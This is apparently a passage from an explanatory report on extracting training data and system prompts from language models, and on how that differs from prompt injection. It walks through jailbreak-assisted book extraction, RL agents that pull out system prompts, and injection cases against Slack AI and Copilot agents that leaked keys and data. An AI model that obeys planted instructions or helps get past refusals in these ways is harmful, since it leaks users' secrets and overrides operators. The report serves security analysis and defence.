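Nasr and colleagues noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and realised at the end of July that some of the output was training text. They told OpenAI on 30 August, worked with the company on a fix, and published on 28 November after the usual 90-day wait. The repetition prompt no longer works, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a plain-language account of the work, distinguishes between an exploit and the vulnerability behind it. A developer can block an exploit by training the model to refuse to repeat a word forever, or by filtering out such prompts. The vulnerability is that the model has memorised text and can be made to depart from its usual behaviour, and blocking one prompt changes neither. The account adds that about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, yet to the team's knowledge nobody had noticed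 that the model could leak training text at such a rate.

### Extracting whole books

The divergence attack gave attackers no control over which training text the model produced. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recover particular books from four commercial models. The standard memorisation test, which Google used in its report on Gemini 1.5 and Meta used for Llama 3, was little help because it covers only 50 tokens and chatbots tend not to finish a sentence that a user has begun.

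Cooper had previously led a team that recovered the whole first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short piece of the book's opening. But Llama's weights are public, so the team could control exactly how the model chose each token. Ahmed and colleagues could only send prompts to the commercial models and read the replies.

They first give the model part of the first sentence or two of a book and ask it to continue. If the reply contains an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the missing part of the opening, they repeatedly ask the model to continue until it refuses, it signals the end of the book, or they reach a limit on the number of requests.

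The researchers supply only the opening of the book. After that, the model continues from its own earlier replies. Each reply has to reproduce only the next short passage, with a growing amount of the book already in the model's context. Reproducing the whole book in one reply would be extremely unlikely. The method works as long as the replies stay close to the original. In many runs, the model reproduced some of the first chapter and then continued with an invented story.

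Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the team used an automated jailbreak that tries many variations of a request until one succeeds.

#### Measuring how much of a book came out

A simple word-for-word comparison would fail on an output this long, because one missing word would spoil the match. Counting every shared phrase would have the opposite problem, since any two novels have some phrases in common. Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised a measure called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

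nv-recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of those words that the output reproduces in order in long, nearly exact passages. To find m, a program finds runs of words that the book and the output share. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words, if the gaps are similar in length in both texts, and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The words in the gaps do not count towards m.

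Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, and then reproduces another 70. The two runs count as a single run of 130 words. If the output also contains a separate run of 90 words from later in the story, that run is too short to count. The nv-recall is 13%, although the model has reproduced 220 words.

The measure therefore tends to understate extraction. It also ignores passages that the model produces out of order, and it counts a passage only once even if the model repeats it. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these omissions because they did not know what was in the models' training data and wanted to count only passages too long to match by coincidence.

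#### What the models produced

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | nv-recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
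| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% each of George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States, and *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. These copies were not perfect. The output for *The Great Gatsby*, for example, repeats some passages many times.

Such results were unusual. The team tried 13 books, and most of the experiments yielded 10% or less. For *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012, all four models failed at the first stage. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

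As a control, the team used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data had been collected. None of the models could continue its opening, so it is unlikely that the procedure was feeding them the text or that they could guess the wording of any novel from its first lines.

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and they usually reported the run that produced the most text. The results show that near-complete extraction is possible for some well-known books, but not what proportion of books it would work for. They are even less informative about private documents, which might appear in the training data only once, whereas a famous novel may appear many times in copies and quotations. An attacker would also need to know how the private document begins.

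The percentages also can't be used to rank the models, because the team adjusted the length of replies and other settings separately for each one, partly to avoid the providers' filters. Changing two of these settings for Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably altered the nv-recall for the Harry Potter book. The researchers also never tried the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, so they don't know whether it would have extracted more text.

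GPT-4.1's score reflects its refusals at least as much as what it memorised. It reproduced about 3,200 words of the Harry Potter book, then stopped at the end of the first chapter. When the team started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, the model produced more of the books, because it sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier. But this version gives the model more help by supplying the first sentence of every chapter, which requires a copy of the book.

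Refusals and filters made extraction harder. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts to jailbreak on the Harry Potter book, compared with 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for most books the two counts differed by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But after the first stage, the three models other than GPT-4.1 usually answered every request for the next part of the same book, often hundreds in a row.

Much of the remaining output retold the books in different words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but wrote a version of its opening scene with the same characters and events. Nv-recall correctly excludes this retelling because it doesn't copy the wording, though copyright law can also cover looser copying.

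Extracting Harry Potter from a model for $120 is of little use to readers, who can buy or pirate the book far more easily. The results matter more to courts deciding whether a model contains copies of the works it trained on, and to developers who had assumed their safeguards would prevent this kind of output.

The team informed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how newer models would respond.

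### Training an agent to extract text

Ahmed and colleagues used the same simple requests for every book, and Nasr and colleagues found their divergence prompt by accident. *LeakAgent* (2024) instead trains a language model to write prompts that make another model reveal hidden text. It resembles the investigators in the previous section, but it targets system prompts or passages of training data rather than harmful or mistaken output.

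The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of correct examples. The agent writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a reward function measures how much of the hidden text the reply reveals. Training then makes the agent more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. A reply that reveals half of a system prompt scores higher than a refusal, so the agent can improve gradually before it extracts the full text. The method also varies the agent's sampling temperature, which affects how widely it explores, and splits the training into two stages when the goal is to extract training data.

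The agent doesn't need the target's weights or probabilities, but whoever trains it must know some of the hidden text to calculate the reward. They can write or collect system prompts and place them in a model themselves, but for training data they need a model whose dataset is public. The researchers used OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and extracted training text with a success rate of only 5.9%. They still found the agent more effective than handwritten prompts and earlier automated methods.

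It was much more successful with system prompts. The researchers report a 100% success rate on apps in the GPT Store. By contrast, the inversion method output2prompt recovered the general purpose of many GPT Store prompts but very little of their wording. This suggests that, at the end of 2024, asking a commercial app for its instructions in the right way still worked better than inversion.

The large gap between the two tasks makes sense. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can copy it directly, and the agent only has to overcome any refusal. Training text exists only in the weights, so the agent has to find a prompt that makes the passage probable. If the model never memorised the passage, there may be no such prompt except one that reveals the text itself.

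That exception creates a problem for any agent rewarded for matching a known passage. The agent could learn to put part of the passage into its prompt and have the target repeat it, as Li and colleagues' investigator did with its harmless phrase. Cooper and colleagues criticise several extraction studies for using prompts that leak the target text in this way. They also tested an existing method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a longer passage and treats finding one as a sign of memorisation. With Llama 2 13B, the method found such a prompt for a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a basketball player's comment from 2026, years after the model's training ended.

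## What an elicited output proves

A model's output is good evidence that it memorised a passage only if the prompt did not supply the text, a model that had never trained on the text would be unlikely to produce it, and the match is too long to be a coincidence. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of output.

| Output | The prompt did not supply it | A model not trained on it would be unlikely to produce it | The match is too long for coincidence |
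|---|---|---|---|
| An invented but plausible phone number | True | False | False |
| A famous quotation | True, if the prompt only asks for it | True | Often false |
| A string forced out by an optimised prompt | Doubtful | False | True, if the string is long |

Any model that has seen phone numbers can make up a new one in the right format. Suppose it writes a valid area code followed by seven random digits, and half the possible numbers in that area are in use. Half of its made-up numbers will belong to somebody, so producing a real number is no evidence of memorisation. The evidence is much stronger if the model also gives a name and the number belongs to that person, because a random guess at seven digits is right only once in ten million. Even a short match can be strong evidence if it is hard to guess.

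Cooper and colleagues tested a Wayne Gretzky remark that is only 17 tokens long, well below the usual minimum of 50. But a model that reproduces it word for word when asked for a Gretzky quotation has almost certainly learned it from somewhere. Many web pages repeat the remark, so the output doesn't show that the model trained on any particular book that contains it.

An optimised prompt, such as one found by GCG, can make a model output text that was not in its training data. A long match from such a prompt is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on the text, because the search kept changing the prompt until the output matched. The prompt may encode much of the text in a form that people can't easily read.

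By contrast, the long passages of *Harry Potter* that Ahmed and colleagues extracted using only the book's opening satisfy all three premises.

### The standard test and its controls

The standard test prompts the model with a 50-token prefix (about 37 English words) and checks the output against the 50 tokens that follow it in the training data. The researcher always takes the model's most likely next token.

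Cooper and colleagues tested whether 50 tokens is long enough by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 1.84%. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% is an overestimate, because it came from one supposedly new passage whose text was in the training data.

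Controls of this kind also show when the prompt itself supplied the text. When Cooper and colleagues told the chat version of OLMo to repeat passages, it copied 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of the new ones. Someone who had tested only the training passages might have mistaken this copying for memorisation.

To judge a single passage, the team calculates how likely the model is to produce it and compares this with the results for N passages that the model has never seen:

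p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

Here k is the number of unseen passages that are at least as likely as the one in question. If k is 4 and N is 999, p is 0.5%, so an unseen passage would score this well only about once in 200 tries. This estimate is valid only if the unseen passages resemble the tested one in source, style and length. Close matches don't always exist. For a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, a researcher would have to use other authors' mysteries, because there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. A high p isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorised the passage, since a different prompt might bring it out.

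Without controls, short matches can produce high figures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study mentioned in the previous section, reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper disputes this in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The fine-tuning study gave the models detailed summaries of successive excerpts, sampled 100 outputs for each, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book.

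In that much text, many ordinary five-word phrases will match by chance. The study discarded matching phrases that appeared in the prompt, but a detailed summary can still steer a model towards the original wording. Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction. But without controls, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorised text.

### Near misses

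The standard test also misses passages that a model has memorised. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most likely continuation from Llama 1 13B matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the passage failed the test. The exact text was almost as likely, with a probability of 14.3% compared with 14.8% for the version with the ellipsis.

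A better measure would add up the probabilities of all continuations that are close to the original, but there are far too many to check. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, changing up to two of 50 tokens gives more than a trillion versions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate of a probability around 0.1% requires about 100,000 samples for each passage.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* introduces a method that needs less computation. The program keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. It extends each one with the model's 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most likely. At the last token, it keeps all 800 candidates and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is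 a lower bound on the probability of a near-verbatim output because the search may have dropped other close matches.

The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It works because a continuation must stay close to the model's top choices to be likely overall. Any token other than the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring the probability of the whole continuation below 0.1%. For the *Gatsby* passage, the search found a total probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text alone.

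The next table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B's training data each version of the test counts as extracted.

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching continuations have a total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest version of the test finds about four times as many passages as the standard version. Rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages published after the training data ended, so guessing alone does not explain the increase. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed only when the test allowed edits. The model could not have produced 1,289 of these word for word when choosing from its 40 most likely tokens at each step.

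A model can also memorise text that nobody could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those for a Dan Brown novel published after the training cutoff. After excluding quotations from older works, they used the most likely passage in the newer novel as the threshold for memorisation. Passages above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

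The threshold was a probability of about one in 10^21. At 1,000 attempts per second, such a passage would probably take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore say researchers should call a memorised passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

### Adversarial compression

A developer can make a model fail the standard test by training or instructing it not to complete certain passages. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a test that a refusal could not defeat. They count a training text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is

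ACR = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and |x*| is the number in the shortest prompt that produces it. If the text has 60 tokens and the shortest prompt has 20, the ratio is 3 and the text counts as memorised. If the shortest prompt has 80 tokens, the ratio is 0.75 and it doesn't. The reasoning is that a short prompt can't contain all of a longer text, so the rest must come from the model's weights.

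The search starts with five random tokens and uses GCG to improve them. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. It may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the reported one. A result of 0.75 could mean only that the search failed to find a shorter prompt.

In tests on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, no prompt was shorter than its target for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for news sentences published after the model's training. For famous quotations, 47% had a prompt shorter than the quotation, and the ratio of target length to prompt length averaged 1.17. In another test, a system prompt forbade Llama-2 7B Chat from producing famous quotations. The model no longer answered an ordinary request for one, but the average ratio for five quotations remained above 4.

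The ratio's most serious weakness is that the prompt can contain part of the text. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' examples, a four-token prompt for a line from *Hamlet* includes the line's opening words run together. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each token it shares with the text. If the 20-token prompt shared eight tokens with the 60-token text, a penalty of one per token would lower the ratio from 3 to about 2.1. They haven't tested this correction, and it would miss a prompt that hints at the text in other words.

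Even without any overlap, a prompt token can carry more information than a token of ordinary prose. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it can carry about 15 bits. If a model needs about 3 bits per token to specify ordinary text, a 60-token passage needs 180 bits, which 12 prompt tokens can carry. Short prompts may therefore exist for passages the model has never seen. Random strings need the full 15 bits per token, which would explain why none of them passed.

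For example, Cooper and colleagues found a 22-token prompt for the basketball player's 23-token comment, a ratio of 1.05, compared with 1.21 for the Gretzky remark. However, they used a looser rule that required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token instead of an exact match. At that minimum, a model that samples its tokens would produce the whole comment only about 9% of the time. The result doesn't strictly refute the original definition, but it suggests that a ratio just above 1 is weak evidence. They loosened the rule because the published code was unreliable. In 16 runs, they found 11 cases where it counted a prompt as successful but the model did not generate the exact text.

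Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's paraphrases of the famous quotations, and 11% still passed. Pythia is unlikely to have trained on those exact sentences, although some may be close to the originals. The team acknowledges that a short instruction to count to 1,000 has a very high ratio of output length to prompt length without any memorisation, and excludes such cases.

For simplicity, they chose 1 as the threshold. They also compared the ratio with how far an ordinary text-compression program could shrink each passage, and far fewer passages passed that test. A high ratio is most convincing when the prompt shares no wording with the text and the same search fails on similar text the model has never seen.

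### Testing for training data directly

A model may have trained on a text without memorising it. Llama 3.1 70B trained on Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct*, for example, but Cooper and colleagues found almost no evidence that it had memorised any of the book. Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it.

Most membership tests measure how well a model predicts a text, without changing the model. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) instead train the model further and see which texts become easier to reconstruct. They give it the beginning of each candidate text, have it write several endings, and reward endings that resemble the real one. They then sample new endings and score each text by how closely these match the original. They hypothesize that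 this training strengthens traces already in the weights, so reconstructions of texts from the original training data should improve more than others.

The obvious danger is that the reward teaches the model the right answer. To limit this, Yin and colleagues compare each attempted ending with a pool containing the real ending and several taken from other texts. The reward is the similarity to the closest match in the pool, whether or not it is the right one. A second version also uses an initial estimate, p, of how likely the text is to be training data, and calculates the reward as

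reward = p·u + (1 − p)·d

Here u is the best similarity to any ending in the pool, and d is the best similarity to a wrong one. If an attempt scores 0.5 for the real ending and 0.2 for the closest wrong ending, the reward is 0.44 when p is 0.8 and 0.26 when p is 0.2.

The table shows how well three methods separated training text from other text. The score is the percentage of the time a method ranked a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen other text, so guessing would score 50.

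| Texts | Sampling without extra training | Active reconstruction | With initial estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book extracts, Llama-2 7B | 73.6 | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| Wikipedia articles, Qwen2-7B | 54.3 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| Scientific papers, Olmo 3 7B | 81.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

The version without the initial estimate did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Scores were even higher when one model had trained on another's reasoning, reaching 98.4 for text from DeepSeek-R1.

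The results for books and papers may overstate what the method can do, because the texts outside the training data were also newer, and it could score well partly by recognising new subjects or language. The Wikipedia test was designed to reduce this age difference, and it produced the lowest scores. A score of 60.6 is much too low to establish that a model trained on one particular article.

The method doesn't recover much text, either. For the book extracts, the best of 32 attempts reproduced 5.7% of the phrases in the real ending, compared with 4.9% without the extra training. An investigator also needs the model's weights and a copy of the text being checked. The method could help a publisher check whether a model trained on its articles, but would not help an attacker recover an unknown document.

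### Personal data from a small Llama model

In *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3*, Sivashanmugam (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B short prompts meant to elicit a password, an account number or an email address. The model produced a password, a bank's name and postal box, and an email address followed by a phone number and a link to a LinkedIn profile. The paper calls this model inversion, but the method is ordinary extraction.

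Sivashanmugam used a web search to check whether some of the outputs were real. The search led to a real person's LinkedIn profile and confirmed that the bank existed and used the postal box given in the output. The paper doesn't say whether the email address and phone number belonged to the person in the profile, or describe any check on the password.

The profile link is weak evidence of memorisation. Many LinkedIn links contain people's names, so a model that invents one from a common name may well match a real profile. The paper hides the end of the link for privacy, so readers can't judge how hard it would have been to guess. The postal box is stronger evidence because a made-up number would probably be wrong, but it is a bank's public address, not private information.

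Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data, so Sivashanmugam could not check the model's output against it, but a control was still possible. The model could have generated a few hundred profile links, and a program could have invented similar ones from common names. If half of each group led to real profiles, one working link would be little evidence of extraction. The paper includes no such comparison and gives no success rate for the model, so it doesn't establish that the prompts extracted anyone's private data.

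### Evidence in court

Copyright disputes have made it a legal question whether a model that produces a text also contains it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper explain that if a model contains a copy of a book, making or downloading the model could infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts it for the book. If the model only assembles the text in response to a prompt, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI are pending in the United States or include US claims, and many concern the training itself.

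In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on this question in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The court found that ChatGPT contained copies of copyrighted song lyrics, which had appeared in its outputs. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

The same court reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the model must copy the songs because people can get the originals out of it. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. That ruling isn't final either. An English court took the opposite view in 2025, finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing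 copy of Getty Images' photographs.

The Munich court's reasoning depends on the same three premises as any other extraction claim. A request that gives only a song's title doesn't supply the lyrics, and a long, exact match would be hard to explain without memorisation. A single line of a chorus would be much weaker evidence, especially if the prompt quoted the line before it.

Two US rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, dealt with training instead. Both judges held that copying books to train a language model was fair use, an exception to US copyright. In *Kadrey*, the judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* authors' claims over pirated copies. Neither ruling decided whether a model that has memorised a book is a copy of it, and Lemley and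 Cooper wrote in 2026 that no US court had faced that question.

They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. On that view, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama would probably produce within 100,000 attempts per passage matters more than the 68.5% it has memorised. Even 100,000 attempts might not count as straightforward to a court. Lemley previously represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

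In the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI complained in 2024 that the newspaper had made ChatGPT reproduce its articles by using "deceptive prompts" that included parts of those articles. If a prompt contains the opening of an article and the model continues it accurately for several hundred words, the continuation didn't come from the prompt, so it is strong evidence of memorisation, however unusual or misleading the prompt was. OpenAI's objection is stronger on the question of how often ordinary readers would get such text and use it instead of the newspaper.

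Plaintiffs in other cases also need to choose their evidence carefully. Cooper wrote the critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* partly because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in court. A claim based on the study's longest passages would be much harder to dismiss than one based on its five-word matches, which would be easy to attack.

The *Times* case has since moved on to whether training is fair use. The US government sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026 (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*), and the news organisations asked the judge in October to reject the companies' argument. The judge had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), and the publishers' claims covered 10.8 million works.

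## How these attacks differ from prompt injection

Inversion and extraction let an attacker learn hidden information, while prompt injection lets an attacker give instructions to someone else's application. These attacks are easy to confuse because an injected instruction can make an application reveal a secret, and a request for a system prompt can count as either kind of attack.

### Direct and indirect injection

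Prompt injection means placing text in an application's input so that the model treats it as an instruction with authority it should not have. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. The attack works because applications built on language models lack separate channels for instructions and data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection*, a short public guide, describes direct and indirect forms. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the application will read, such as a web page, document or email, and the victim is often the person using the application.

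Suppose a café's web page lists its menu and opening hours, and also contains a sentence in white letters on a white background asking AI assistants to summarise the page as a poem. A customer asks an assistant what time the café closes. The model receives the page's text along with the question, and answers in verse. The customer didn't ask for a poem, and the café had no right to decide how somebody else's assistant replies. The model could instead have given the closing time and mentioned the odd hidden request without following it.

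The same weakness is serious when an assistant can read private data. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, includes a 2024 test of Slack AI by the security firm PromptArmor. Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages. A tester with an ordinary account posted a message containing instructions in a public channel. The victim had stored an access key in a private channel that the tester couldn't read. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the key and the tester's message, and followed the instructions. Its reply contained a link with the key built into the address, so clicking the link would send the key to the tester's server.

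Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's commentary, warns that injected text saved in an assistant's memory or document collection can also affect every later conversation in which the assistant reads it.

A jailbreak defeats a model's safety training, whereas an injection gains authority within a particular application. A user can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt and reads no outside documents. Some security guides nevertheless treat jailbreaking as a kind of injection, including *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. It counts any user input that directly changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways as a direct injection, even if the user did it by accident. But OWASP says that developers can build some safeguards against injection into an application's system prompt and input handling,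 while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

### What each attack depends on

The input to an application's model usually has up to three parts, which are the system prompt s, the user's message u, and outside material d, such as the text of a web page. The model assigns each possible output y a probability that depends on all three:

p(y | s, u, d)

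In an injection, the attacker writes part of d (indirect) or u (direct) to make a chosen output likely. Language model inversion instead infers s or u from the output y. Memorised training text doesn't have to be in s, u or d, because the model's weights encode it.

Prompt injection exploits an application's failure to separate instructions from data, while model inversion exploits the information in a model's outputs or weights. The table compares them on four points.

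| | Prompt injection | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret lies | Anywhere the application can reach, if there is a secret at all | In the prompt or the training data |
| Whose authority the attacker takes | The operator's or the user's | Nobody's |
| Whether the model must follow the attacker's instructions | Yes | No, ordinary answers can be enough |
| Which repair would work | Keeping outside text from acting as an instruction, and limiting what the application can do | Revealing less in outputs, or keeping the secret out of the model and its prompt |

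Some injections can make money for an attacker without revealing any secret. In another 2024 test in MITRE's catalogue, the security firm Zenity sent an email to a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's messages. The email contained false bank details for a supplier and told Copilot to use that email as its only source. An employee who asked Copilot where to send a payment would get the attacker's account number.

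Other injections reveal secrets that inversion could not recover. MathGPT was a public app that had GPT-3 write Python code to solve math problems and then ran the code. A tester used prompts to make GPT-3 write other code, which revealed the app's key to OpenAI's service when the app ran it. The key was stored on the app's server and had never been in GPT-3's training data or input, so GPT-3's output probabilities contained no information about it.

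Prompt injection can also work without the attacker seeing the model's output. The hidden sentence works even though the café's owner never sees the customer's conversation. Someone trying to infer a hidden prompt, however, has to see the model's replies, probabilities or activations.

Even a perfect defense against one kind of attack would not stop the other. If an application could guarantee that text from outside sources never acted as an instruction, the café's poem and the attack on Slack AI would both fail, but an attacker could still infer the system prompt from the application's answers. Hiding all probabilities and removing every confidential detail from the system prompt would leave much less to infer, but it would not prevent the café's poem.

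### Cases that test the distinction

#### A user asks for the system prompt

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot what instructions it has. If the company never told the model to keep them private, the model is answering an ordinary question, and the customer has not overridden any instruction. If the company did, and the customer finds a wording that gets an answer anyway, the customer has overridden the company's instruction. This attack is both a direct prompt injection and an extraction of a hidden prompt.

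Separating instructions from data would not prevent direct injection, where both parties are usually entitled to instruct the model. A customer's message to a company's chatbot, for example, is supposed to be an instruction, so the model would need to give the company's instruction priority over the customer's. The proposed distinction between instructions and data therefore fits indirect injection better.

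#### An attacker infers the prompt from ordinary answers

Output2prompt is an inversion method that reconstructs a system prompt from an app's answers to ordinary questions. It involves no prompt injection, because the operator would be happy for the app to answer every question and the app behaves as the operator intends.

Willison described the method of Zhang and colleagues as a way to extract an app's hidden prompt without prompt injection. He saw it as confirmation that protecting system prompts is not worth the effort. He compared them to the code a website sends to a browser, which a developer can make harder to read but should expect determined people to see. This advice suits a prompt that only sets a chatbot's tone. It also means that an operator should never put a password in a system prompt, even with an instruction to keep it secret.

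#### A model drifts into its training text

In the divergence attack, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, a request users are allowed to make. The model output training text only after it stopped following the instruction, whereas prompt injection works because the model follows an instruction it should have ignored.

The prompt was still adversarial, and it would count as a direct injection under OWASP's broad definition, since a user's input changed the model's behaviour in an unexpected way. But OWASP covers injection in a separate entry and lists a news report about this attack in the references for *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*. That classification is more useful, because removing every instruction-following error from ChatGPT's applications would have left the memorised text in the weights.

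#### An attacker hides a computed string in a web page

An attacker with a model's weights could use a search method such as GCG to compute a string that makes a chosen output likely, then hide the string in a web page for an assistant to read. This attack combines inversion in the broad sense (the search) with indirect prompt injection (the delivery).

MITRE has no single entry for it either. The entry on jailbreaks covers nonsensical strings of tokens that a program has optimised. Another entry covers ways of hiding an injection from people, such as tiny letters or text the same colour as the background, and the entry on indirect injection covers how the injection is delivered.

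A computed string doesn't look like an instruction, so a filter that searches web pages for commands addressed to an AI could miss it, as could a person who found the hidden text. Strictly separating instructions from data could still limit the damage, for example if the application never let a web page trigger an email, whatever text the page contains.

The attacker also may not know the text that will surround the string. The search methods in earlier sections computed the whole prompt, but here the string will sit between a system prompt and a user's question. A string that works with one question may fail with another, so the attacker would need one that works, on average, across many plausible system prompts and questions.

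#### An attacker uses a recovered system prompt to write an injection

Inversion can help with this problem. Suppose an attacker has three candidate injections and knows that an application uses one of two equally likely system prompts.

| Injection | Success with system prompt 1 | Success with system prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

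Without further information, the attacker's best choice is C, which succeeds 60% of the time. If inversion reveals which system prompt the application uses, the attacker can choose A or B accordingly and succeed 90% of the time. Even if the attacker identifies the prompt correctly only 80% of the time, acting on that identification succeeds 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), which is still better than C. A method that recovers only the general meaning of a system prompt could therefore help someone plan an injection.

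An attacker who discovers a language model's system information and then uses it to write malicious prompts carries out two attacks, which are labeled separately. MITRE has an entry for the first, which it describes as a way to learn what a system can do and to write better malicious prompts.

A test by Zenity shows a similar sequence on a working system, though the researchers mostly used injections to gather the information. They built a customer service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The agent read incoming emails, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant.

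The researchers first emailed the agent an instruction to reply to an address they chose. From the reply, they inferred that an AI agent was reading the inbox, that incoming email activated it, and that it could send email. By sending further messages, they learned that it could read a file of customer accounts and retrieve records from a sales database. Their final prompt made the agent collect the file and all the records and email them out. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the prompts from the test no longer work, but MITRE notes that other prompts may work.

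The inference from the first reply resembles inversion on a very small scale, since the researchers learned about the hidden system from its output. But they got that output by making the agent follow a stranger's instruction. If the agent had treated incoming emails only as requests to forward, the test would have stopped at that point.

### Proof Pudding

A flaw in the email filter Proofpoint Email Protection is sometimes cited as an example of model inversion, although it involved neither a language model nor the recovery of hidden training data. The attack, known as Proof Pudding, came from Landers and Pearce, two consultants at Silent Break Security, which tested its clients' defences by attacking them. In their conference talk *42* (7 September 2019), they discussed how such testers could use machine learning. They also published their code for the attack.

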